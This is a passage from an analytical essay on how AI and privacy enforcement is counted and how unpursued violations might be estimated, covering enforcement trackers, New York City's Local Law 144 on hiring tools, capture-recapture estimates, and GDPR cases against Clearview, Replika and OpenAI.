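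A cure notice, which gives a company time to fix a breach and avoid a penalty, is even harder to classify. Francis and colleagues counted fifteen public enforcement actions in 2025 under the states' new comprehensive privacy laws, compared with three in all earlier years combined. Five of the fifteen are Texas lawsuits against television manufacturers, and none of the five includes a claim under the new privacy law. In a footnote to each, Texas warns that it will add such claims if the manufacturer does not fix the alleged violations. Francis and colleagues treated that warning as a public cure notice, a choice they disclose in a footnote. A third of their total therefore depends on how they coded the Texas cases. Without those cases the total is ten, which is still a large increase.

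Most cure notices are not public. Connecticut's attorney general sent one to the ticket seller TicketNetwork, found the response inadequate, and settled for $85,000. If TicketNetwork had repaired its privacy notice in time, it would probably never have appeared in a tracker. The five Texas notices are counted because Texas included them in lawsuits, but a private letter that led a company to comply would be left out.

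### Steps, fines and conduct

The Italian case against OpenAI shows how much the choice of unit can change a total. Italy's data protection authority fined the company 15 million euros in 2024, partly for training ChatGPT on personal data without a legal basis, but an Italian court annulled the fine in 2026 after OpenAI challenged it. The Clearview AI cases raise a different problem. The Dutch, Italian, French and Greek authorities each fined Clearview for collecting billions of facial images from the internet. According to Surfshark, the fines total about $105 million and Clearview has paid none of them.

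The next table applies the trackers' rules to both matters, ignoring their limits on which firms they cover.

| Counting rule | OpenAI in Italy | Clearview in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| One row per step, as in the Centre for Future Generations tracker | at least 3 | at least 4 |
| One row per decision, as in GDPRhub | 2 | at least 4 |
| One row per fine, as in the CMS tracker | 1, or 0 after removal | 4 |
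| One row per company and type of misconduct, as in EPIC's grouped count | 1 | 1 |
| Fines in force and paid | 0 | 0 |

For OpenAI, the three steps are the fine, the application to the court and the judgment, and any recorded step of the investigation would add another. The judgment adds a row even though it cancels the sanction. Counting rows could therefore make a regulator that loses many appeals look more active than one whose fines companies pay without appealing.

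Counting steps gives a rough idea of how much work authorities and courts do. Counting by company and misconduct gives a better idea of how many kinds of behaviour have drawn a response. Only the last row contributes money to the expected penalty, and legal costs and any orders would have to be added separately.

Annulled fines also show whether a tracker updates its old entries. Surfshark leaves the OpenAI fine in its total and marks it as annulled. CMS made an exception to its March 2026 deadline to account for a Luxembourg court's decision to overturn Amazon's 746 million euro fine. It was right to do so, because that one correction is larger than the total fines most countries could plausibly record in a year.

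The datasets also date actions differently. If a state announces an investigation in 2020 and settles in 2022 without filing a lawsuit, Bernstein and Frascella date the action to 2022. Troutman records when an action began, so it would probably use 2020. CMS counts fines in the year it added them to its database, so an old fine found in 2026 adds to the growth for 2026. Some of the 502 fines that CMS added between its last two reports may therefore have been imposed before that period.

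A single batch of letters can also be recorded in different ways. The Commission's first formal information requests under the AI Act went to more than 30 companies, according to MLex, so a tracker could record them as one row or more than thirty. A tracker that requires a named company could leave them out if the Commission has not published the recipients. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026, but a tracker that relied on Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) would put them in September.

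### Private settlements

The largest item on Surfshark's list is a private settlement, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to end a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. Apple's $250 million settlement over its marketing of AI features was also private, so neither is an enforcement action. Such lawsuits can deter companies as much as a fine can, so there is a case for tracking them, but they are evidence about courts and plaintiffs rather than about whether a regulator enforces its rules.

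The ten AI fines on Surfshark's list add up to $3.59 billion, or $1.84 billion without the two private settlements. Excluding OpenAI's annulled fine and Clearview's unpaid ones leaves three public penalties, against Meta, Google and Amazon, none of them known to be unpaid. These total about $1.72 billion, and more than four-fifths of that is Meta's settlement with the Texas attorney general over facial recognition.

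The TRAL Tracker, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute introduced in *Tracking tech related litigation*, also combines private lawsuits with regulatory actions. It is meant to follow technology cases wherever they arise, mainly in US federal courts, so a user who wants to measure enforcement has to sort the cases by who brought them.

### Two totals for the same period

Troutman published the first edition of its report in two versions, a web page called *Privacy, Security & AI Enforcement Report* (2026) and a PDF called *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026). Both cover 2020 to April 2026, but the web page has 314 activities and the PDF has 307.

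| | Web page | PDF |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | 314 | 307 |
| Privacy | 203 | 203 |
| Cybersecurity | 75 | 68 |
| AI | 36 | 36 |
| Actions with a monetary settlement | 69 | 63 |
| Total of settlements under $40 million | $241.1 million | $195.8 million |
| Median of those settlements | $632,500 | $530,000 |

All seven extra rows are in cybersecurity, so the AI total is unaffected. They increase the number of activities by about 2 percent, but they raise the total of the smaller settlements by 23 percent and their median by 19 percent. This has some practical importance because Troutman recommends the median to companies as a planning figure.

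The extra rows seem to lack usable dates. The web page breaks the smaller settlements down by year, and the yearly amounts add up to $195.8 million, the PDF's total. The headline figure includes the additional $45 million, but no year does. For the first four months of 2026, the web page also lists 48 actions in a summary box, 46 in a chart and 43 in the full list.

Both versions leave out 37 actions that North Carolina took on one day in August 2025 against companies that carried robocalls. Including them would raise the web total to 351. Troutman discloses the exclusion and gives a sensible reason, which is that one coordinated campaign would distort the state rankings. But it keeps other sweeps in the data, so the exclusion depends on a sweep's size, not its type.

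The PDF's settlement total for early 2026 also omits two large settlements that the PDF itself describes as happening in those months. California settled with a car company for $12.75 million, and Alabama settled with a gaming platform for $12.2 million. The total is only $560,000, from two other settlements.

Troutman also reads too much into cases without payments. It reports that about three-quarters of investigations and actions end without one, and suggests that good compliance and early cooperation help. But the dataset has no closing dates, which Troutman gives as the reason it cannot calculate how long cases take. An investigation that ended in an agreement without a payment therefore looks the same as one that opened last month and may still lead to a large fine.

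### Fines that never happened

Some records describe events that never happened. By mid-June 2026, a site of short, apparently machine-written news summaries was carrying a false report titled *EU AI Act Delivers First Enforcement Actions*. According to the report, the European AI Office had fined three companies a combined 47 million euros for using high-risk AI systems without the required assessments or human oversight. The supposed offenders were a hiring platform, a credit-scoring tool and a system for monitoring public spaces. The page is undated, doesn't name the companies and credits the story to Wired.

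The details are plausible, because the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists recruitment software, credit scoring and remote biometric identification among the act's high-risk uses. But the duties for such systems did not apply in June 2026, so nobody could yet have broken them. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, until an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, both confirm. The amendment came into force only on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so the earlier date still stood in June.

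The AI Office could not have imposed the fines either. Its formal powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, and the regulation governing Commission proceedings that may lead to such fines entered into force on 10 August. Late that month, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had just used its AI Act powers for the first time. It had asked developers for information but had not fined anyone.

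A sanction can be genuine only if the rule applied at the time of the conduct and was enforceable at the time of the decision. The reported 47 million euro sanction meets neither condition, and a researcher can establish this from two dates in the law, without finding the original story.

This test catches only reports that come too early. An identical page published in 2028 would pass, so the next step is to look for the authority's own decision, press release or case number. A missing official record is a strong reason to leave a fine out, but it doesn't prove the fine is false, because some authorities withhold names or publish late. Ruohonen and Hjerppe excluded cases that rested only on media reports, and their rules on documents and data together removed about a quarter of the archive. Such strictness is justified for the AI Act because a few false rows would distort a very small count.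 Three would change little among CMS's 3,062 rows, but the correct number of Commission fines under the AI Act was zero in June 2026.

### Fields a sound dataset needs

Most of these problems are avoidable if the compiler records enough about each step for users to apply their own counting rules. The necessary fields are:

- the authority, the company and, for joint actions, every participating authority
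- whether a public authority or a private party brought the case
- the legal basis, with the dates on which the rule became applicable and enforceable
- the type of step, with separate codes for guidance, informal actions, formal proceedings, sanctions and court rulings
- one identifier for the case and another for the underlying conduct, so that Clearview's four fines can count as four or as one
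- the connection to AI, recorded as a tag with a written definition
- separate dates for the conduct, the step, its publication, its entry in the dataset and the end of the case
- the amount imposed, the amount left after appeal and the amount paid, along with any order to delete data or change a product
- a link to an official document, and a log of every row that the compiler adds, changes or removes

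## Estimating the violations nobody pursued

Suppose a tracker lists ten enforcement actions under an AI rule in one year. The list would be the same whether the regulator pursued half of the 20 violations companies committed that year or 1 percent of 1,000. To calculate the enforcement rate, researchers also need to estimate the total number of violations.

Complaint counts, which people often use to estimate GDPR violations, miss violations that the people affected don't notice. For example, a job applicant rejected by software usually gets the same email as one rejected by a recruiter. The alternative is to examine companies directly, which researchers and auditors have done most thoroughly for a New York City law on hiring software.

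### Local Law 144

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", roughly software that scores or sorts candidates for a job or promotion. According to the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

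The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The impact ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish an audit with a very low ratio and still comply.

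For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for these audits and notices in late 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Most of the 391 employers came from a list of firms that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

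Wright and colleagues explain why this result does not show 95 percent non-compliance. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

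They list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. Some involve no breach, since the employer may not use such a tool, may have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may send the notice by email. Others look like breaches, such as using a covered tool without knowing about the law, or commissioning an audit and keeping it private. An employer may also have posted everything on a page that nobody can find.

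Of the 267 employers with New York jobs, 253 had no visible audit, so anywhere from zero to 253 could have broken the duty to publish one. If a quarter of the 267 used covered tools, about 67 employers had to publish an audit and about 53 of them were in breach. If only the 14 employers with visible audits used covered tools, none was in breach. Even those 14 may not all have used covered tools, since one employer in the study published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

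What counts as one violation is also unclear. The law sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but Wright and colleagues note that it does not specify whether violations are counted per system, per applicant or per job posting. An employer that screens 2,000 people without notice has committed either one violation or 2,000, so a researcher should probably count employers instead.

Wright and colleagues also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs in order to comply. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had avoided the tools altogether despite the absence of enforcement. These employers changed their conduct because of the law, but a search for audits cannot distinguish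 them from employers that ignore it.

Auditors provide better evidence of hidden violations. In interviews for a companion study, several described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the 0.8 ratio, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits that Wright and colleagues analysed were below it. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Any employer that kept using a tool without publishing its audit broke the law. The interviews make it hard to believe that there were no violations, but they aren't enough to estimate the number, even roughly.

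A longer search did not solve the problem. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report said more than 98 percent used applicant-tracking software. The gap between those figures is not a violation rate, because such software often includes automated screening but not always of a kind that the law covers, and some of the companies may hire nobody in New York. The city also keeps no central collection of audits, and employers often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Unless somebody saved a copy, researchers can't check whether those employers complied the year before.

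### Thirty-two companies, reviewed twice

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

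If all 17 were real breaches and the department's one finding was among them, it detected about 6 percent of the breaches in the documents it chose to examine. Regulators usually detect few breaches because they don't look for them, but these officials looked and missed most of what the auditors saw. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

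The 17 are potential violations, though, and nobody has ruled on them. They are also issues and not companies, so a few bad audits could account for many of them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that they concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that offers employers help with such audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

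The result also can't be extrapolated to the whole city. The department took the 32 companies from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore left out every employer that had posted nothing, the group where the most basic violation, failing to publish a required audit, would be found. The 32 may well be among the more compliant employers in New York.

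The Comptroller's staff also tested whether complaints reached the department. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the city council in June 2025 that it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The auditors posed as complainants and called 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer.

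Multiplying telephone complaints by four would correct only for lost complaints from people who knew enough to call. Most applicants learn about a hiring tool from the notice that the law requires employers to send. If an employer sends no notice, applicants are less likely to complain, so the worst violations may produce the fewest complaints.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. Non-compliance may not be widespread among the city's employers, but these steps were the most likely way to find out.

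Sources disagree about whether the department could have looked harder for violations. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's audit, as Timko and Schmidt summarise it, found that the law allows proactive enforcement and the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, since the department cited a shortage of resources rather than a lack of power. Mayuga had also told the council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

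Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, took over the department in early 2026. In March, he told the council that it had an authorized headcount of 484 and 425 active staff (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). By his May testimony, which has the same title (Levine, 2026), the authorized headcount had risen to a record 561, but active staff had fallen to 409. Counting budgeted posts would therefore have shown growth when the department had fewer people to investigate violations. Both testimonies list many cases and settlements under other laws, but neither mentions Local Law 144.

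In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a city AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws. The following month, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advised companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to inventory their hiring tools. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warns employers not to assume that quiet enforcement means low exposure, because often only a structured review can detect violations of this law. These warnings are lawyers' forecasts, and law firms sell compliance advice, but the point about structured reviews fits what happened with the 32 companies.

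### Counting incidents

Researchers can also start from publicly reported harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI systems that failed or hurt someone. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) narrows the database's 1,365 records to 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and other cases outside its subject.

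They then used automated text analysis to search the reports and the database's fields for signs that the companies had met duties that apply after a system's release. These duties came from the AI Act, the GDPR and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For example, they drew evidence of monitoring from how an incident was detected and from keywords about monitoring.

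Two of Mumtaz and colleagues' results look like the missing denominator, the total number of violations with which enforcement actions could be compared. They classify 77.1 percent of incidents as non-compliant with Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. Of the 219 incidents to which they considered the GDPR applicable, 92.2 percent had too little evidence to judge compliance.

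Both figures seem to reflect much the same fact, that the reports did not mention a safeguard. Mumtaz and colleagues treated this omission as non-compliance under the AI Act, but mostly as insufficient evidence under the GDPR. They found only 4.1 percent of the GDPR incidents non-compliant, but the figure would have been 96.3 percent if they had treated omissions as they did for Article 72. The figures therefore depend far more on how omissions are labelled than on what the companies did.

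When a news report doesn't mention a compliance measure, that is weak evidence that the developer lacks it. A journalist who writes about a chatbot's dangerous medical advice has little reason to ask whether the developer has a monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect a limit of the reporting and that their coding does not replace a legal judgment, but they still describe the 77.1 percent as non-compliance.

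A more basic problem is that Article 72 did not apply to any of these incidents, so none of them violated it. The study appeared in May 2026, and the duties for high-risk systems were not due to start until August 2026 even before the EU postponed them. The results also appear to cover all 480 incidents, although these come from many countries and include systems that the act would not class as high-risk. The NIST framework is voluntary, so nobody can violate it.

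Mumtaz and colleagues give the most weight to comparing incidents by who detected them. Companies' own monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, and outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators detected the rest. They rate 87.5 percent of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3 percent of the others. They caution that 24 is a small number, that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses problems that companies fix quietly.

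The comparison is also partly circular, because how an incident was detected is one of the two inputs to the Article 72 rating. If a company's monitoring caught the problem, the incident goes in the internal group and the detection also counts as evidence of monitoring, so a large gap was almost certain. The study's significance test (p < 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't correct for the circularity.

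The same method works better for events that a reporter would probably mention. Mumtaz and colleagues found that 57.5 percent of incidents involved a recall, suspension or removal of the system, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. A company that withdraws a product after a scandal usually makes the news, so a lack of coverage is better evidence that there was no withdrawal than that there was no monitoring plan.

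For measuring enforcement, the database is more useful as a list of candidate cases, so I would not code compliance from the reports.

For each incident, a researcher could check which rules applied at that time and place, and then whether any authority acted against the company. This would give the share of publicised harms that drew an enforcement action. It would omit violations that cause no visible harm, such as failing to publish a bias audit.

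### Two lists and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the number of violations if two groups search for them separately.

Suppose a regulator finds 20 violations, outside auditors find 30, and 6 are on both lists. The auditors found 6 of the regulator's 20, or 30 percent. If they were equally good at finding the violations that the regulator missed, their 30 violations are 30 percent of the total, and the total is 100. In general,

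estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) / overlap = (20 × 30) / 6 = 100.

The two lists contain 44 different violations, so 56 escaped both searches, and the regulator found one violation in five.

Both lists have to cover the same period and use the same definition of a violation, and someone has to match the cases between them correctly. The estimate is also unstable when the lists share few cases. It would be 150 with 4 shared cases and 75 with 8.

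The assumption most likely to fail is independence, which means that being on one list does not affect a violation's chance of being on the other. Let k be the auditors' chance of finding a violation that the regulator also found, divided by their chance of finding any given violation. If the true total is N, the formula gives on average about N/k. Suppose the true total is 100. If the auditors follow up the regulator's press releases, k might be 2, so the overlap rises to 12 and the estimate falls to 50. If they avoid companies that the regulator is already investigating, k might be 0.5, so the overlap falls to 3 and the estimate rises to 200.

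The lists can be dependent even if the regulator and the auditors never communicate, because some violations are easier for everyone to find. In the next example, 20 of the 100 violations are conspicuous and 80 are hidden. The regulator and the auditors search independently within each category. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

| | Violations | Regulator finds | Auditors find | Both find |
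|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20 | 12 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Hidden | 80 | 8 | 12 | 1.2 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 30 | 12 |

The estimate in the bottom row is 50, half the true number. Applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct numbers, 20 and 80, but this requires knowing which group each violation belongs to. Company size might be a rough guide, since journalists and regulators both focus more on famous employers.

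The New York lists show how easily lists can fail to be independent. They cover published audits rather than violations, but the arithmetic is the same. The department took its 32 companies from other people's lists. If one list is copied from part of another, the overlap equals the length of the shorter list, and the formula returns the length of the longer one, which implies that nobody missed anything. Gerchick and colleagues checked their list against those of other researchers. This was a sensible way to make it more complete, but it makes the lists unsuitable for this estimate. Wright and colleagues found that their early collection was largely identical to one that civil society groups assembled later. This could be because both groups found nearly everything or because they searched the same obvious places.

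The two reviews of the 32 companies do not help either. The formula gives 17 if the department's one finding was among the auditors' 17, and it divides by zero if not.

Some violations, such as a bad audit that only the employer and its auditor have seen, have no realistic chance of appearing on any list, so the formula leaves them out however carefully the searchers work. Searchers also tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, which lowers the estimate further. It is usually safer to treat the result as a minimum, unless there is reason to think the searchers avoided each other's cases.

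### Random inspections

The most useful additional data would come from inspecting companies at random. Suppose the ten enforcement actions from the start of this section took place in a city with 10,000 employers, and each violation involved a different employer. An inspector who visited 100 employers at random would find 10 violations on average if the city had 1,000, but only 0.2 if it had 20. The chance of finding none would be about 3 in 100,000 with 1,000 violations and about 82 percent with 20, so 100 visits would almost always be enough to tell which of the two numbers is right.

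The inspectors would need the power to see how recruiters use the software. Without it, they would face the same null compliance as the Cornell students. They would also need to be good at spotting violations. A second team could estimate how many they miss by re-inspecting some of the same companies, as the Comptroller's staff did. The cost does not look prohibitive. Levine testified in March that the department did more than 52,000 inspections in a year across all its laws, although checking a hiring algorithm surely takes longer than most of them.

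Where random inspections are impossible, records from vendors and auditors could narrow the range of estimates. Software vendors know which employers buy their tools, and auditors know how many audits they have sold. Comparing those totals with the audits on public websites would give a rough count of missing audits, though the law would not cover some buyers. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which could help if it also counts the employers that use them.

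A regulator's closed files also help in estimating how many violations it didn't pursue. If it examined 500 randomly chosen companies, took action against ten and documented why the other 490 were compliant, its records are good evidence that most companies comply. If it opened only ten files, all after complaints, the same ten actions provide almost no evidence about the other companies.

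## European data protection authorities and AI

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so European data protection authorities have one of the longest enforcement records in digital law. Most of that record does not involve AI, but it shows what tends to happen to large fines after they are announced. The AI cases have mostly gone badly for the authorities.

### Fines since 2018

According to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026), the fines with complete data that authorities had published by 1 March 2026 total about 6.11 billion euros. The ten largest account for 4.21 billion of that, or 69 percent. Ireland imposed nine of the ten. Six were against Meta's companies and make up 45 percent of the total. Without the ten largest, the average fine falls from 2.28 million euros to about 710,000.

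The CMS tracker counts only published fines, while the European Data Protection Board gets its figures from its members, the national authorities. EDPB (2026) lists 2,161 fines for 2025. CMS added 440 in roughly the same period, so its tracker seems to include about a fifth of the total.

| Authority | Fines in 2025 | Total, million euros | Average, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | 530.8 | 132.7 million |
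| France | 84 | 486.9 | 5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | 48.1 | 96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | 45.2 | 140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | 15.0 | 79,000 |
| Slovakia | 542 | 0.5 | 865 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | 1,161.0 | 537,000 |

Ireland and France together imposed 4 percent of the fines and 88 percent of the money. One Irish fine, 530 million euros against TikTok for sending users' data to China, was 46 percent of the European total. (The text of the Board's report gives a total about 15 million euros lower than its table. The rows add up to the figure in the table.)

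CMS's running total of fines rose by 488 million euros over the year, less than TikTok's fine alone, probably because CMS removed Amazon's annulled fine of 746 million euros. Adding that fine back gives about 1.23 billion euros of new fines, close to the Board's figure.

### How many cases end in a fine

noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) used the Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023 to calculate that 1.3 percent of cases ended in a fine, counting both complaints and the authorities' own investigations. Slovakia had the highest rate, 6.84 percent. Ireland's was 0.26 percent, France's 0.10 and the Netherlands' 0.03.

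noyb wants more complaints to end in fines, but official figures give nearly the same answer. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts over 6,680 fines by late 2023 and over 100,000 complaints a year. Over five and a half years, that is

6,680 / 550,000 = 1.2 percent.

A case can end without a fine for good reasons. Some complaints are unfounded, and the authorities had settled over 20,000 amicably. Authorities can also issue reprimands and orders. In 2022, German authorities received 32,300 complaints and adopted 3,261 decisions with some corrective measure, a ratio of about 10 percent. The ratio was 5 percent in Spain, 1.5 percent in France, 0.7 percent in Italy and 0.13 percent in the Netherlands. These ratios are rough, since some of the decisions came from the authorities' own investigations or from complaints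 made in earlier years. Differences in policy, and in what each authority records as a complaint, are more plausible explanations for the gaps than differences in compliance, since German and Dutch companies surely don't differ by a factor of nearly 80 in how well they comply.

The Dutch figure also shows the limits of a rate that doesn't account for the severity of penalties. In 2024, just after the period noyb studied, the Dutch authority fined Uber 290 million euros, the only non-Irish fine in the top ten.

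In EDPB (2023), a submission to the Commission from a year before noyb's analysis, the authorities say that they use their powers "whenever appropriate" and don't have enough staff or money. Most authorities told the Board that their resources were insufficient, and 57 percent said they were not properly equipped for cross-border cooperation. noyb replies that more money has not helped much so far. The Dutch authority's budget grew by 62 percent in four years without a significant rise in fines, and in 2023 it spent almost 37 million euros and imposed 1.98 million euros in fines.

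I don't think income from fines is a good test of a regulator that also handles complaints and gives advice, but the Dutch figures suggest that a bigger budget is not enough by itself.

noyb also compares the 378 fines that Spain's data protection authority imposed in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets. A speed camera detects the offence and proves it in the same moment. That is a reasonable comparison for an unlawful cookie banner, which anyone can see, but not for an AI model, because investigators first have to find out which personal data the developer used and why.

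### The one-stop-shop

Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop*, the authority in the EU country where a company has its main European establishment leads cases about the company's cross-border handling of personal data. This lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If it accepts their objections, it revises the draft. If it doesn't, the Board settles the dispute with a binding decision, and the lead authority adopts a final decision on that basis. Another authority can step in alone only in an emergency, on its own territory and for at most three months.

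Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest cases. Critics have long called it a bottleneck. ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases* covered a 2021 report which found that the Commission had sent only four draft decisions to the Board in three years. The Commission rejected the findings and questioned the statistics. Two years later, according to Agence Europe, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected that 83 percent of the cross-border complaints the Commission received ended in an "amicable resolution", and that the Board had overturned 75 percent of the Commission's decisions in European cases.

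According to the European Commission, the median complaint in Ireland closes in three months, which puts the country among the five fastest. But Ireland's large inquiries take years. For example, the inquiry into TikTok's data transfers to China began in September 2021 and ended in April 2025.

The other authorities' objections add time, but they have also made penalties harsher. By 2023 the Board had settled nine disputes, and each time it told the lead authority to change its draft decision. noyb attributes almost 1.6 billion euros of Irish fines against Meta to two cases that had to go through the Board first. In 2025 the Board adopted no binding decisions, which it presents as progress in building consensus. It could also mean that lead authorities produced few drafts that other authorities had reason to dispute. A new EU regulation will set deadlines for cross-border investigations from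 April 2027.

The one-stop-shop does not cover companies with no establishment in the EU. Any national authority can act against such a company for what the company does in the authority's own country, without waiting for the others. Several of the best-known AI cases started this way.

### Clearview AI

Clearview sells facial-recognition searches, mainly to law enforcement. It has no European establishment, so four authorities fined it separately for much the same conduct. Italy, Greece and France each fined it 20 million euros in 2022. France added 5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it had. The Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million in September 2024, about a year and a half after opening its investigation, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024).

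These amounts add up to 95.7 million euros, which fits the "nearly 100 million" in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Surfshark's total of $105 million is about 90 million euros at that article's exchange rate, so it probably leaves out the French addition.

Solomon (2025), a Greek newsroom working with Italy's IrpiMedia, found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid nothing, and Surfshark's 2026 list shows no payment either. Clearview could not appeal the Dutch fine because it never filed the objection that Dutch law requires first. In the expected-penalty formula, the fine therefore had a 100% chance of surviving appeal, but it went unpaid. The authorities have little to seize because Clearview has no European offices, and American courts do not usually collect fines for foreign governments.

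In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. PPC Land reports that it relies on a section of Austria's data protection act that makes some GDPR breaches a crime, and that it targets executives as well as the company. A criminal case is harder for executives to ignore than a fine on a company with no European assets, because they could be arrested on a trip to Europe. But prosecutors must first take up the complaint, and it is unclear whether they have.

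By then, Clearview was advertising a database of more than 60 billion images. The Dutch authority had put it at more than 30 billion a year earlier.

### Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot made by Luka, a company in San Francisco. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, mainly because of risks to children. In April 2025 it fined the company 5 million euros. It found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data, had given users inadequate information and had no working age checks at the time of the 2023 order. The Garante also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the underlying model.

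CMS cites the fine as its example of enforcement against AI. Whether Luka has paid it or challenged it in court is unclear.

### OpenAI in Italy

The Garante also acted quickly against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later it issued an emergency order that stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so the Garante did not need to wait for a lead authority.

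The investigation took until 2 November 2024, and the Garante announced the result in December. Along with the 15 million euro fine, it ordered a six-month public information campaign in the Italian media. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the fine the first under the GDPR for generative AI. ADVANT Nctm, a law firm, lists five alleged failures:

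- not notifying the Garante of the March 2023 data breach
- having no legal basis for training its models on personal data
- an inadequate privacy policy
- a lack of age verification
- not running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered earlier

The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court considered only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that Italy was not the competent authority. OpenAI had set up an Irish establishment in early 2024, after the alleged breaches but before the Garante's decision. The Garante had kept the case on completed breaches and sent Ireland the file on any that were still going on. The court held that dividing the case this way was not enough. According to PPC Land (2026), its reasoning was based almost entirely on the one-stop-shop.

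The ruling therefore leaves open whether training ChatGPT on personal data broke the law. Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) confirms that the ruling annulled both the fine and the order for a media campaign. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court on points of law, but it is unclear whether it has.

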